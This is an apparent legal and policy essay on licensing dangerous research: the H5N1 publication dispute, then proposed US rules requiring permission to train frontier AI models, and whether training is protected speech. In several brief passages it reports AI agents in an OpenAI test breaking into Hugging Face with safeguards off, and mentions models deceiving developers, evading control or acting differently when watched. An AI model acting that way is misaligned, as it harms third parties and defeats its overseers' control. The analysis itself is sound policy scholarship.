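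*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the White House issued a policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012. The policy applied to federally funded work. A grant condition that required official approval of the paper itself would face the objection that Judge Greene accepted in the *Stanford* case, though the government has a far better reason to review a paper on a virus that might kill millions than one on preliminary results about an artificial heart.

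If officials had merely delayed, Fouchier's paper could not have appeared in *Science*, but *The Progressive* would have been free to print its article. Once a judge grants an injunction, however, it can block publication just as effectively, and a court order applied to *The Progressive* for about six months.

The burden of proof matters especially in these cases because there is so little evidence. Nobody could calculate the chance that a terrorist would use the H5N1 papers, or that a health worker would use them to stop an outbreak. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale has argued, in a passage Enemark quotes, that those who want to do and publish such research should have to make "a convincing argument" that the risks of disseminating it are insignificant. Under *Freedman*, the censor bears the burden. When neither side can prove much, whoever has the burden will usually lose, so Imperiale's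 rule would keep many papers secret that the *Freedman* rule would release.

### Reviewing the experiment first

Many people on both sides of the H5N1 dispute agreed that the review had come too late. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* points out that the research was ready to publish before officials fully knew its results. NSABB had proposed a system of earlier oversight in 2007 and, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, was still waiting for an official response when the two papers arrived. In 2012 the board repeated that researchers should identify such problems early, and later gain-of-function policy has followed that approach.

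Reviewing research before it starts has clear advantages over reviewing it before publication. A researcher who is refused at the start can choose another project instead of losing years of work. Reviewers can also consider the danger of an escape, which blocking the paper would not reduce at the original laboratory, and if they refuse the project, the dangerous paper is never written.

Fouchier's project had already passed review. NIH had agreed to fund it some years earlier, his laboratory had met the safety rules, and he had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. To identify the danger at the start, reviewers would have had to predict a result that, according to Van der Bruggen, surprised Fouchier himself.

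The Dutch academy of sciences recommended considering misuse at the funding stage and again during the research, and proposed a permanent commission to help researchers. In October 2014 the government declined to create the commission, preferring to rely on its own export-control and biosecurity offices. The academy regretted this, partly because those offices were not independent.

If reviewers refuse an experiment that they would have allowed had its results been certain to stay secret, they are restraining the paper before anyone has written it. Early review has then moved censorship to an earlier stage rather than replaced it. After the *Progressive* case, readers could at least compare the article with the government's warnings, but nobody can do that with a paper that was never written.

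Reviewing experiments also cannot prevent every demand to censor a text. Morland had no laboratory or grant, so the government could have intervened earlier only by controlling his reading, visits and interviews.

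## Proposals to require permission before training an AI model

No federal law requires a company to ask permission before training an AI model. Training is a computation that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and it can occupy a large data centre for months.

Supporters of a training licence want developers to need permission before they train a model, partly because a model can do harm before anyone buys it. In July 2026, AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks, for example by running programs) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A law that controlled only public releases would not have covered this internal test, and a training licence would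 have helped only if its conditions also covered testing.

### The parts of a training licence

Suppose a company plans to train a model over 100 days using 10^27 arithmetic operations. If the law required a licence for training, the company could not legally start until an official approved the run.

Congress would first have to define which training runs need a licence. Counting the operations used in training is a popular method because a company can estimate the number in advance. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens would need a licence, because training it would take about 1.2 × 10^26. With 30 trillion tokens it would take 9 × 10^25 and need no licence, although the two models might be almost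 equally capable.

A threshold based on capability would cover dangerous abilities directly, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. A threshold based on company size would be easy to check and would spare university laboratories, but it would miss a small company training a dangerous model.

The company would then submit a plan. It might describe the training data, the results from smaller models of the same design, how the weights would be protected from theft, and the tests to be run during training. The official would need a standard for judging the plan. With a fixed list of precautions, the company would know what to do and a court would have something to check. A broad test, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks, can cover dangers that nobody listed, but two honest reviewers may apply it differently, as review boards do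 with "reasonable" risks.

Congress could give the power to grant permission to a department, an independent commission or a government-approved private body. It would also need to set a deadline for decisions and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. The company could then be free to start training, as with drug trials at the FDA, or have to keep waiting, as researchers do with a review board. A 60-day wait would cost $300 million if the company had a data centre sitting idle at $5 million a day.

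A licensing system could also include inspections during training and appeals against refusals. Penalties have to be large compared with what a company gains by cheating. A single fine of $10 million would not stop a company from training a model it expected to earn $1 billion.

### Permission to train and permission to release

People sometimes confuse a training licence with several milder rules. If the law required only notification, the same company would tell the government about the run and start at once. Under an audit rule, an outsider would check whether the company had kept its safety promises, and a bad report might lead to a fine, but the run could go ahead. If the law required permission to release, the company could finish the model and use it internally, but could not sell it until the government agreed.

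Requiring permission before release lets reviewers test a finished model. But the review comes too late if the company has already lost control of the model or somebody has stolen the weights.

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency to license powerful models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body. Several later bills concern the release of models instead. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying with the programme. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would also create a framework for testing models before deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act of the same month would instead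 require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to suspend them or shut them down.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, comes much closer to a training licence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would need government authorisation, or a charter, to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and approval before deploying them. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules, including a requirement to submit "pre-development plans", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

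Advanced AI development would stop until the department was running and had its rules and review procedures in place. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets no deadline for this work. Since the department would have to hire staff before it could write the rules, the pause could easily outlast several training runs. An author waiting for a slow licensor has the same problem, though Congress would have chosen this delay deliberately.

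The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, so no plan to build it could win approval. The sponsors have already changed how they describe superintelligence. The summary released with their 3 September announcement covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their 23 September press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The later description is narrower because it no longer includes a model that only matches human abilities. Neither description makes clear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

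The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Help with weapons is a fairly definite danger, but deception is much broader. A chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive people, so a regulator who took the phrase literally could forbid almost any modern model. The sponsors presumably intend something narrower, since Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

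He is also worried about models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he called the bill's treatment of this process critical. A release licence would suit this process poorly, because a company might use such a model in its own research for months and never offer it to the public.

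Company decision-makers and others who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets, and the department could order them to take a dangerous system off the internet or disable it. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Because the penalties are so severe, many researchers would avoid even lawful work if it were close to an unclear legal boundary.

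### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a company start a training run without permission. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the company's money:

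- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and undergo an independent audit every year.
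- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough.

The higher duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A start-up that spent $12 billion on models but had almost no revenue would count as an ordinary frontier developer. It could train the most capable model in the world without a framework, an audit or an IVO.

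The Commerce Department official in charge of the scheme could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds, including the one for computation, but not lower them. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 2.5 × 10^25, which the law would not cover.

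The timetable would also let a company do most of its training before publishing its framework. Once the law was a year old, a company that newly qualified for the audit would have 90 days to publish. A 100-day training run that began on the day it qualified would be almost over by that deadline.

#### What the verifier decides

An IVO must assess whether the company's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving help with weapons that is not publicly available, by acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did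 it, or by evading control.

This definition is clearer than a ban on systems that can deceive people. The FRONTIER Act counts deception as a safety incident only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The final judgement is still very loose. An IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, without a reliable figure for either.

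The bill would give IVOs a reason to be cautious. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Being too cautious is not among the grounds for revoking a licence. Review boards face the same imbalance. But an IVO depends on the companies that hire it, which also gives it a reason to be lenient. The bill would require IVOs to prove their independence from the industry and the Government Accountability Office to report on the market every year.

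#### Emergency orders

An IVO could not itself stop a training run. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed the final order based on a new finding. Without a renewal, the two orders could last a total of 135 days, longer than the whole training run in the example.

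The company could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The Common Rule gives no such rights to a researcher whose study a review board rejects. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would matter to Anthropic because the government issued an order against its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

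Violating an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. A company that spends $10 billion over three years spends about $9 million a day, so the fine for a single violation could roughly double its costs. Without the criminal penalty, a company with a very valuable model might still pay the fine.

### The June 2026 order and the prospects of the bills

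President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a voluntary review of frontier models that lasts up to 30 days, and expressly does not require licensing. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the review as a process for sharing models with the government before public release. A company that wants federal contracts may find it awkward to decline, but the order does not legally require approval before a company releases a model or trains one.

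The table shows how the three schemes would apply to the company with the 100-day run, assuming the company is large enough for the FRONTIER Act's higher duties and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has ended.

| | Before the run | During the run | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Submit a plan and get authorisation | Accept federal monitoring for dangerous abilities | Get federal approval |
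| FRONTIER Act | No permission needed | Follow its own published framework, and stop if the Secretary issues an emergency order | Publish a report on the model |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | No permission needed | No duty | Share the model for review if it chooses |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded in September that the FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees in July, and Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders and Casar bill remains in committee. The November 2026 elections did not directly change this, because the old Congress sits until January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

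Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won back both houses. Even if Congress passed it, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### Schemes modelled on research review

Some proposals call for reviewing AI research plans instead of licensing companies or models. A June 2026 paper on verifying restrictions on AI research suggests preregistration, in which researchers file their plans before they begin. Medical researchers already do this for many trials, so readers can compare the published results with the original plan. In AI, an inspector could compare the plan with records of what the company's computers did.

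Preregistration would work best for a few large experiments. A laboratory that tries a thousand small ideas a week would need 25 full-time reviewers if each plan took an hour to read, and many of the ideas would change after the first result. The rule could exempt small experiments, but a laboratory might then pursue forbidden research as a series of small experiments. Companies would also worry about revealing their best ideas in the register, so they would probably insist on keeping it secret. Outsiders would then be as badly informed as they are about review boards.

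Stanford University has tried a milder kind of review. Its Ethics and Society Review asks researchers to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines discusses the statement with the researchers, who must finish the process before they can receive money from participating grant programmes. The panel can consider the long-range effects that an IRB must ignore.

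Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), working with a large AI grant programme at the university. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to submit future projects, and 58 percent felt the process had influenced the design of their research. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The panel most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, misuse, and who was represented in the data.

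These results suggest that the review was not too burdensome, since researchers who hated it would be unlikely to volunteer to repeat it. They do not show that it prevented any harm. Stanford's panel could also withhold a grant, which would give it no leverage over a company that pays for its own training.

Companies can review themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI issued a statement about making safety cases before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. Writing one forces a company to explain what it is relying on, but a company that judges its own safety case can approve a weak one when a competitor is catching up. A training licence would give the decision to someone outside the company.

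### Abilities that nobody can see in advance

Unlike a reviewer of a drug trial, who knows which drug the patients will take, a reviewer of a training run has to approve a model that does not exist yet, and its developers cannot fully describe what it will be able to do.

Developers can predict some things about a model. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported predicting the model's average error at guessing the next token from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted the model's success on some programming problems, but acknowledged that other abilities were hard to predict. Developers cannot tell from a small improvement in average error whether a model has learned to find flaws in a bank's software. The reviewers of Ron Fouchier's flu research faced a similar problem.

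This is a serious objection to a licence that is granted or refused once, before training starts. The licence does little if the official approves whatever looks harmless on paper, but refusing whatever might turn out to be dangerous means refusing nearly every large training run.

#### Approval in stages

The usual answer is to approve the training run in stages. At the start, the official would judge what he can inspect, such as whether the company protects the weights from theft, can stop the run, and has agreed on tests. Later decisions would depend on what the model can do at each stage of training.

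A model's abilities tend to depend on how many times its training computation has doubled, so it makes sense to test after each doubling and not at equal intervals. At a steady speed, the run of 10^27 operations reaches 10^26 on day 10. Tests would then follow on days 20, 40 and 80, and at the end. The licence could specify beforehand what happens after each result. The run would continue automatically after a low score and need better security after a higher one. If the score was above a set limit, the run would stop until the official decided whether it could continue.

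Stopping for a week at each of the first four tests would cost $140 million if the data centre costs $5 million a day. The company could avoid most of this by testing a saved copy while the run continued, but early in the run the copy would quickly go out of date. A week after day 10, the model would have used 70 percent more computation than the copy. A week after day 80, the difference would be only about 9 percent. It therefore makes sense to keep the early tests short and do the slower, more thorough ones later.

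Staged approval reduces the guesswork but does not remove it. A poorly designed test may miss a dangerous ability, and a model could behave differently when it is being watched. Developers often add abilities in a final phase of training that uses little computation, or by giving the finished model new tools, so an approval schedule based only on the number of computing operations could miss the most important change.

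The company will also fight a refusal harder on day 80, when it has spent $400 million on the run, than on day 10, when it has spent $50 million. Limits agreed in advance would help the official resist this pressure, provided he could still respond to a danger the limits did not cover.

### Who would gain from a licence

Critics fear that large companies would end up controlling the body that licenses them. A regulator needs people who understand frontier training, and many of those people work for the companies or may want to work for them later. Biosafety committees have a similar problem.

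Some people from the AI industry might make very strict regulators. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that he was not speaking for his employer and that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

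Rules against conflicts of interest help limit company influence but not political influence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who runs the FRONTIER scheme and would issue the emergency orders. A president with a grudge against a company could pressure both officials. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder to control, though probably slower to act in an emergency.

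A licence may also protect established companies even if no one has captured the regulator. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run but 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million run. Exempting smaller runs answers much of this objection, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers exempt them quite generously. But the exemptions don't help a challenger that has just reached the frontier and needs permission to compete there.

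A pause could favour the established companies even more. They could keep selling their existing models, while a rival with a better design would have to wait. The sponsors could correctly reply that the pause also stops the established companies from getting further ahead, but customers would have little reason to switch in the meantime.

Casar rejects relying on the companies' voluntary promises. He told reporters that letting an industry act on its own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That fairly describes drugs and aircraft, but most software companies don't need permission to write or sell a program, so he still has to show that frontier training is more like making a drug than writing ordinary software. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for his side, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

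### Thresholds that are vague or out of date

The FRONTIER Act's numerical threshold is easy to apply but will miss some dangerous models. The Sanders and Casar bill targets dangerous abilities more directly, but it leaves companies unsure what it covers. Biologists are similarly unsure what the new gain-of-function policy covers.

A licensing system could use the threshold only to decide who must apply, and use tests to decide what happens next. A company would then know from the start whether it needed permission, and nobody would have to treat every large model as dangerous. The regulator would need the power to lower the threshold as well as raise it. Companies would dislike reductions because a run they had planned for two years might then need a licence, so a fair rule would give notice and exempt runs already under way unless they posed an urgent danger.

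A threshold for requiring permission would still miss a dangerous model that was trained cheaply. Lowering it enough to catch that model might also bring in hundreds of harmless projects. Where to set it depends on how much damage the worst model could do, which is also a consideration in regulating laboratories that work with pathogens. It also depends on how quickly the regulator could clear the harmless projects.

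### Foreign competitors

The most common political objection is that China would keep training models while American companies waited for permission. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead. If he is right, a pause would give away an advantage without making the technology safer.

Sanders answers that the United States and China can make an agreement, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. His bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence and use export controls to slow its development abroad. But the domestic pause would begin without waiting for China to agree, and Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to that. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable"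 deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Roll Call reports that he praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but thought a more measured approach was necessary.

People disagree largely because they fear different things. Someone who mainly fears that China will use a powerful model against the United States has good reason to oppose a pause in only one country. Competition with China is a weaker argument for someone who thinks any company might lose control of such a model, because an American model that escaped would be dangerous even if the United States were ahead. On this view, slowing American companies would remove one source of danger, though it might also let a less careful competitor take the lead.

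The objection is also much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a licence with a firm deadline. If the official has to answer within two weeks, the company with the 100-day run loses two weeks, or less if it prepares its application while still building the data centre. A lead that a two-week delay would erase is not worth very much. If the official may take a year, the competitor could complete three 100-day runs before the American company starts its first.

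## Whether training an AI model is protected speech

A company could challenge a licensing requirement in court by arguing that training a model is speech, so the government may not require permission for it. The courts have given little guidance on this. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, or whether the text a language model produces is.

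Whether training a model is protected speech depends largely on what the law restricts. Suppose a computer scientist at a university trains a small model on old newspapers that all supported one party, to see whether it picks up the party's opinions on subjects the papers never mentioned. The model has 100 million weights and is trained on 2 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. The company with the 100-day run wants to use 10^27 operations. A law could restrict any of five things that both projects involve.

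| | What a licensing law might forbid | Strength of the speech claim |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Publishing the method or results without approval | Very strong |
| Source code | Sharing the training program without approval | Strong if the author publishes it for other people to read |
| Model weights | Creating or releasing them without approval | Uncertain, and weaker if the company keeps them secret |
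| Outputs | Letting people use the model without approval | Fairly strong, but disputed |
| Training computation | Running the training program without approval | Weak, unless the official judges the choice of data or opinions |

If a licence is required only for training, the requirement directly restricts only the computation. But without that computation, there are no weights or outputs, and a computer scientist has no results to publish.

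### Court decisions on computer code

The main cases began with encryption. In the 1990s, federal export rules required a licence to publish some encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his encryption program's source code, the version that people write and read. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The dissenting judge called such code "a building tool". The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs.

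*Bernstein* is not binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later that year to rehear the case, but never did because the dispute had become moot.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The judges thought a program's function should matter later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict the program.

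*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley had posted it online in both source and object code. The Second Circuit accepted that both kinds of code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another, but upheld the law against such programs because it targeted what they did to a DVD. The court also held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, and that a program does not become speech just because a person has to click a button to start it.

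The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, took a stricter approach on 12 February 2026, in an opinion reprinted with Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company sued, and the court ruled against it.

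The judges agreed that code can be speech but refused to assume that it is, because code is "inherently functional". Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code expresses ideas. The court told judges to consider:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

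The judges rejected comparing code to a musical score because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. They thought code was closer to a navigational chart, which conveys information but has been treated by courts as a product. Because Defense Distributed had not given enough facts to apply the test, the court did not decide whether its files were speech.

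On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 26-184). It argues that the Third Circuit broke with *Junger* by considering a program's function before deciding whether the First Amendment applies. The petition also raises a dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, which the justices could take up without addressing the question about code.

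New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Supreme Court asked for a response in September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), listed no ruling on the petition as of 2 December. According to Defense Distributed, a federal judge in Florida adopted the new test two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision.

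### Research papers and source code

Some people want the government to classify AI research as it does nuclear secrets, which would make it illegal to publish certain papers. The judge imposed this kind of restraint on *The Progressive*. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that a paper threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, a standard from the Pentagon Papers case. In September 2025 they doubted that it could, because no AI had yet shown such destructive power. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, but an attack on one company falls far short of that standard and would be a poor reason to suppress the computer scientist's paper about newspapers.

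Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms too, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them with each other. If the computer scientist posts her training program so that others can check her work, she has a good claim under *Junger* and a reasonable one under the Third Circuit's test. The company's claim is weaker if it never shows its program to outsiders, although its own engineers communicate through the code.

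Neither claim is a strong argument against a training licence, which leaves people free to share a program and stops them only from running it on a large scale. Similarly, a person can have the right to publish plans for a still without having the right to distil whisky.

### Model weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one and because the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But that court left the question open, and the court in *Corley* held that object code is protected when one programmer shares it with another. The comparison therefore helps their argument less than they suggest.

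Something can be speech even if people cannot read it. A digital recording of a protest song, like a model's weights, is a long list of numbers that only a machine can read, yet a ban on the file would restrict the song. Unlike the recording, however, the weights have no fixed message. A model can produce a poem, a tax return or an attack on a bank, depending on what somebody asks it to do.

How people use the weights could matter a lot under the Third Circuit's test. The computer scientist might release her weights so that other researchers can look for the newspapers' opinions in them, which is a fairly ordinary form of scientific communication. If the company keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, it is hard to see whom it is addressing through the weights themselves.

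### What a model writes

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), argue that the First Amendment probably protects what a model writes. The model has no rights, but the company that made it and the people who use it do. Users have a right to read what they like, and may also be using the model to help write something of their own.

Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. In his view, the company isn't speaking because it built a system that can produce almost any output, including things that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. He contrasts this with a video game, whose makers set out to convey something. Salib does not want full free-speech protection to block safety laws meant to stop dangerous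 outputs.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues strongly for protection, relying partly on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people send in a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that if Americans may read foreign propaganda, they may read a chatbot's answers. Unlike a chatbot's answers, the propaganda was written by people, but he thinks a text's effect on its reader matters more than its source.

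Barthold also argues that AI companies act as editors when they pick training data, set a model's objectives and decide what the model should refuse to do. He thinks these choices are the same sort as a social media company's selection of posts, which the Supreme Court described as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A majority agreed with that description, though the Court did not need it to decide the case.

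In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. A federal judge in Florida took up this question in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. The judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled.

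Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because Pollock could look at the finished canvas before he showed it to anyone, while usually nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The argument from readers' rights is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the company meant.

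Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting courts to protect a model's outputs as the user's speech but not as the model's own.

None of this settles whether the government may license training. Salib's article and the one by Volokh and his co-authors are about outputs. A person could believe that the First Amendment protects every sentence a model writes and still want inspectors to check how the company builds the model. The First Amendment protects newspapers too, but their printing plants have to obey fire regulations. Barthold discusses training, but mainly to show that a model's outputs reflect its maker's choices. The laws he criticises, such as bans on AI companions for children, restrict what models may tell people. He accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use.

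Mark and Scher expressly include training in the licensing they defend, although most of their argument concerns safety tests and the release of finished models. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, adds a caution to the abstract (Mark, 2025) that the analysis is a starting point and not the final word.

### The case that a training licence restricts speech

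The best argument against a training licence is that an official who approves a training plan may end up approving opinions. A company has to decide which books and websites its model will learn from and how the model should handle abortion, religion or a disputed election. If the official can refuse permission until the plan changes, he has power over a source that millions of people consult.

As an example of what officials might want, Barthold cites President Trump's July 2025 order that language models used by the federal government be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The government probably has wide freedom to choose the models it uses. But if it put the same condition in a training licence, it would be deciding what users could learn from every large model in the country.

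Calling the model a product doesn't fully answer this objection. A printing press is a product too, and English governments controlled speech partly by controlling who could print. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The state had exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so the tax fell on only a few large publishers. A company could argue that AI depends on computation as newspapers depend on ink and paper, and that a threshold of 10^26 operations likewise burdens a handful of companies whose products discuss politics.

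The company's argument is stronger if the law depends on what the model might write. For example, the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced would ban systems that can deceive people, and deception usually takes words. When the government objects to the content of speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that the law is narrowly tailored to it.

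Mark and Scher accept that instructions for a biological weapon are speech and that a rule requiring companies to test for them may be content-based, but they think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching designated terrorist organisations peaceful ways to resolve conflict. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. *Holder* shows that courts may accept a somewhat speculative danger. But the government had already named the terrorist organisations in that case, whereas a training licence would apply before anybody dangerous had asked the model for anything.

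### The case that it restricts conduct

Hamburger wrote about research on people, so applying his argument to AI takes some guesswork. His absolute ban on licensing covers only traditional forms of language, and a model's trillion numbers are not one of them. Running a data centre for 100 days to train a model looks much more like developing a drug, which he accepts the government may license, than publishing a pamphlet. While a company waits for permission to train a model, it can still publish anything it likes, including whatever its existing models write.

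Requiring a licence for every computation above 10^26 operations would easily pass his test of whether a law applies regardless of a person's purpose, but it could cover a huge weather simulation that endangers nobody. Requiring one only for general-purpose AI is harder to defend on his terms, because it singles out machines that produce language. The government would answer that it singles out these machines because they can also act.

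The government's answer is strongest when the model does harm without persuading anyone. An AI agent breaks into a company's computers by sending them commands, which *Corley* does not treat as speech. The Third Circuit likewise said that a law against distributing destructive viruses does not automatically violate a programmer's freedom of expression. Officials who fear such attacks have a reason, unrelated to anyone's opinions, to control training.

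The answer is weaker if officials fear that a terrorist will learn from a model how to make nerve gas, because the harm then comes from a person reading a text and following it. The gain-of-function policy raises the same difficulty where it directs reviewers to consider information that somebody could misuse.

A threshold based on computation helps the government's case because it ignores content. A model trained on party newspapers and one trained on chemistry textbooks need a licence at the same number of operations. If a court accepts that the rule is content-neutral, it will probably apply something like the *O'Brien* test. Preventing attacks on hospitals and banks is surely an important enough interest, but the government would still have to explain why developers must get permission in advance and why it could not rely on inspections or fines.

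A neutral threshold also helps to answer the argument from *Minneapolis Star*. Minnesota had no good reason to single out newspapers, because it could have raised the revenue it wanted by taxing businesses in general. A government worried about powerful models cannot address that danger with rules for businesses in general. It can also defend an exemption for small training runs if small models are less dangerous.

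Even if training is speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licence as an "administrative prior restraint", their term for a licensing system that may be lawful if it has procedural safeguards like those in *Freedman*. Hamburger would reject licensing words, whatever the safeguards. But his objection applies only if training counts as words, and under his own distinction it probably doesn't.

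### A small experiment and a very large run

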